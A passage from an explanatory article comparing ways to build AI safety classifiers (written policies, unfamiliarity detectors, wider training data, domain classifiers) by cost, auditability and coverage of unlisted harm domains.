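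All the versions come from the same 1,000 cases, so the classifier saw more formats but no new kinds of harm. Pham and colleagues say they don't claim robustness to entirely new safety domains. The method would help with a familiar danger that appears in an agent's log instead of a chat window, but there is no evidence that it would help with a new danger such as mirror bacteria.

### Compared with a domain classifier

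An operator could instead add a domain classifier and apply stricter rules to some subjects, as OpenAI does with biology. The options differ in what they cost, in how easily a reviewer can check a decision, and in what happens to a domain that nobody has listed:

| | Main cost | What a reviewer can check | A domain on nobody's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Reading the rules for every text | The rule the classifier names | Missed, unless a rule describes the effect |
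| Detector of unfamiliar texts | Reviewing false alarms | The distance and the nearest known examples | Flagged if it looks unfamiliar |
| Wider training data | Collecting and labelling examples | Only the score | Caught if it resembles a known harm |
| Domain classifier | Labelled data for each domain | The domain assigned to the text | Treated under the ordinary rules |

A domain classifier takes little compute to run, since it only has to recognise a subject. A policy is easy to change, but applying it takes more compute for every text, especially if the classifier reasons about it. Li, Zhao and Xiao trained a classifier to compress its reasoning into ten internal steps, and it ran about 11 times faster than Qwen3-4B with written reasoning. With yes/no questions like Shieldstral's, the compute needed grows with the number of rules, because each question needs its own pass.

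A classifier can name a rule that had little to do with its verdict, so policies are harder to audit than they look. The small classifier from Augmented Policy Training often correctly flagged a finance prompt without identifying which rule it broke. It beat the larger Llama classifier on verdicts, but its F1 for naming the category was only 0.39, compared with 0.53 for the Llama classifier. An operator can at least repeat Li, Zhao and Xiao's check by deleting the named rule and running the text again. A domain label is simpler to verify, since a person can see whether a text is about biology, but it doesn't explain why the text is dangerous.

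The detector is the only option that looks for cases unlike the training data, but it can miss a dangerous request that resembles familiar ones. The question about the pond ice uses everyday words and probably resembles many harmless questions about winter and children. A request about mirror bacteria would resemble ordinary microbiology questions. A rule about deaths or self-replicating organisms would be more likely to catch both, provided the classifier can work out what would happen if someone acted on the answer.
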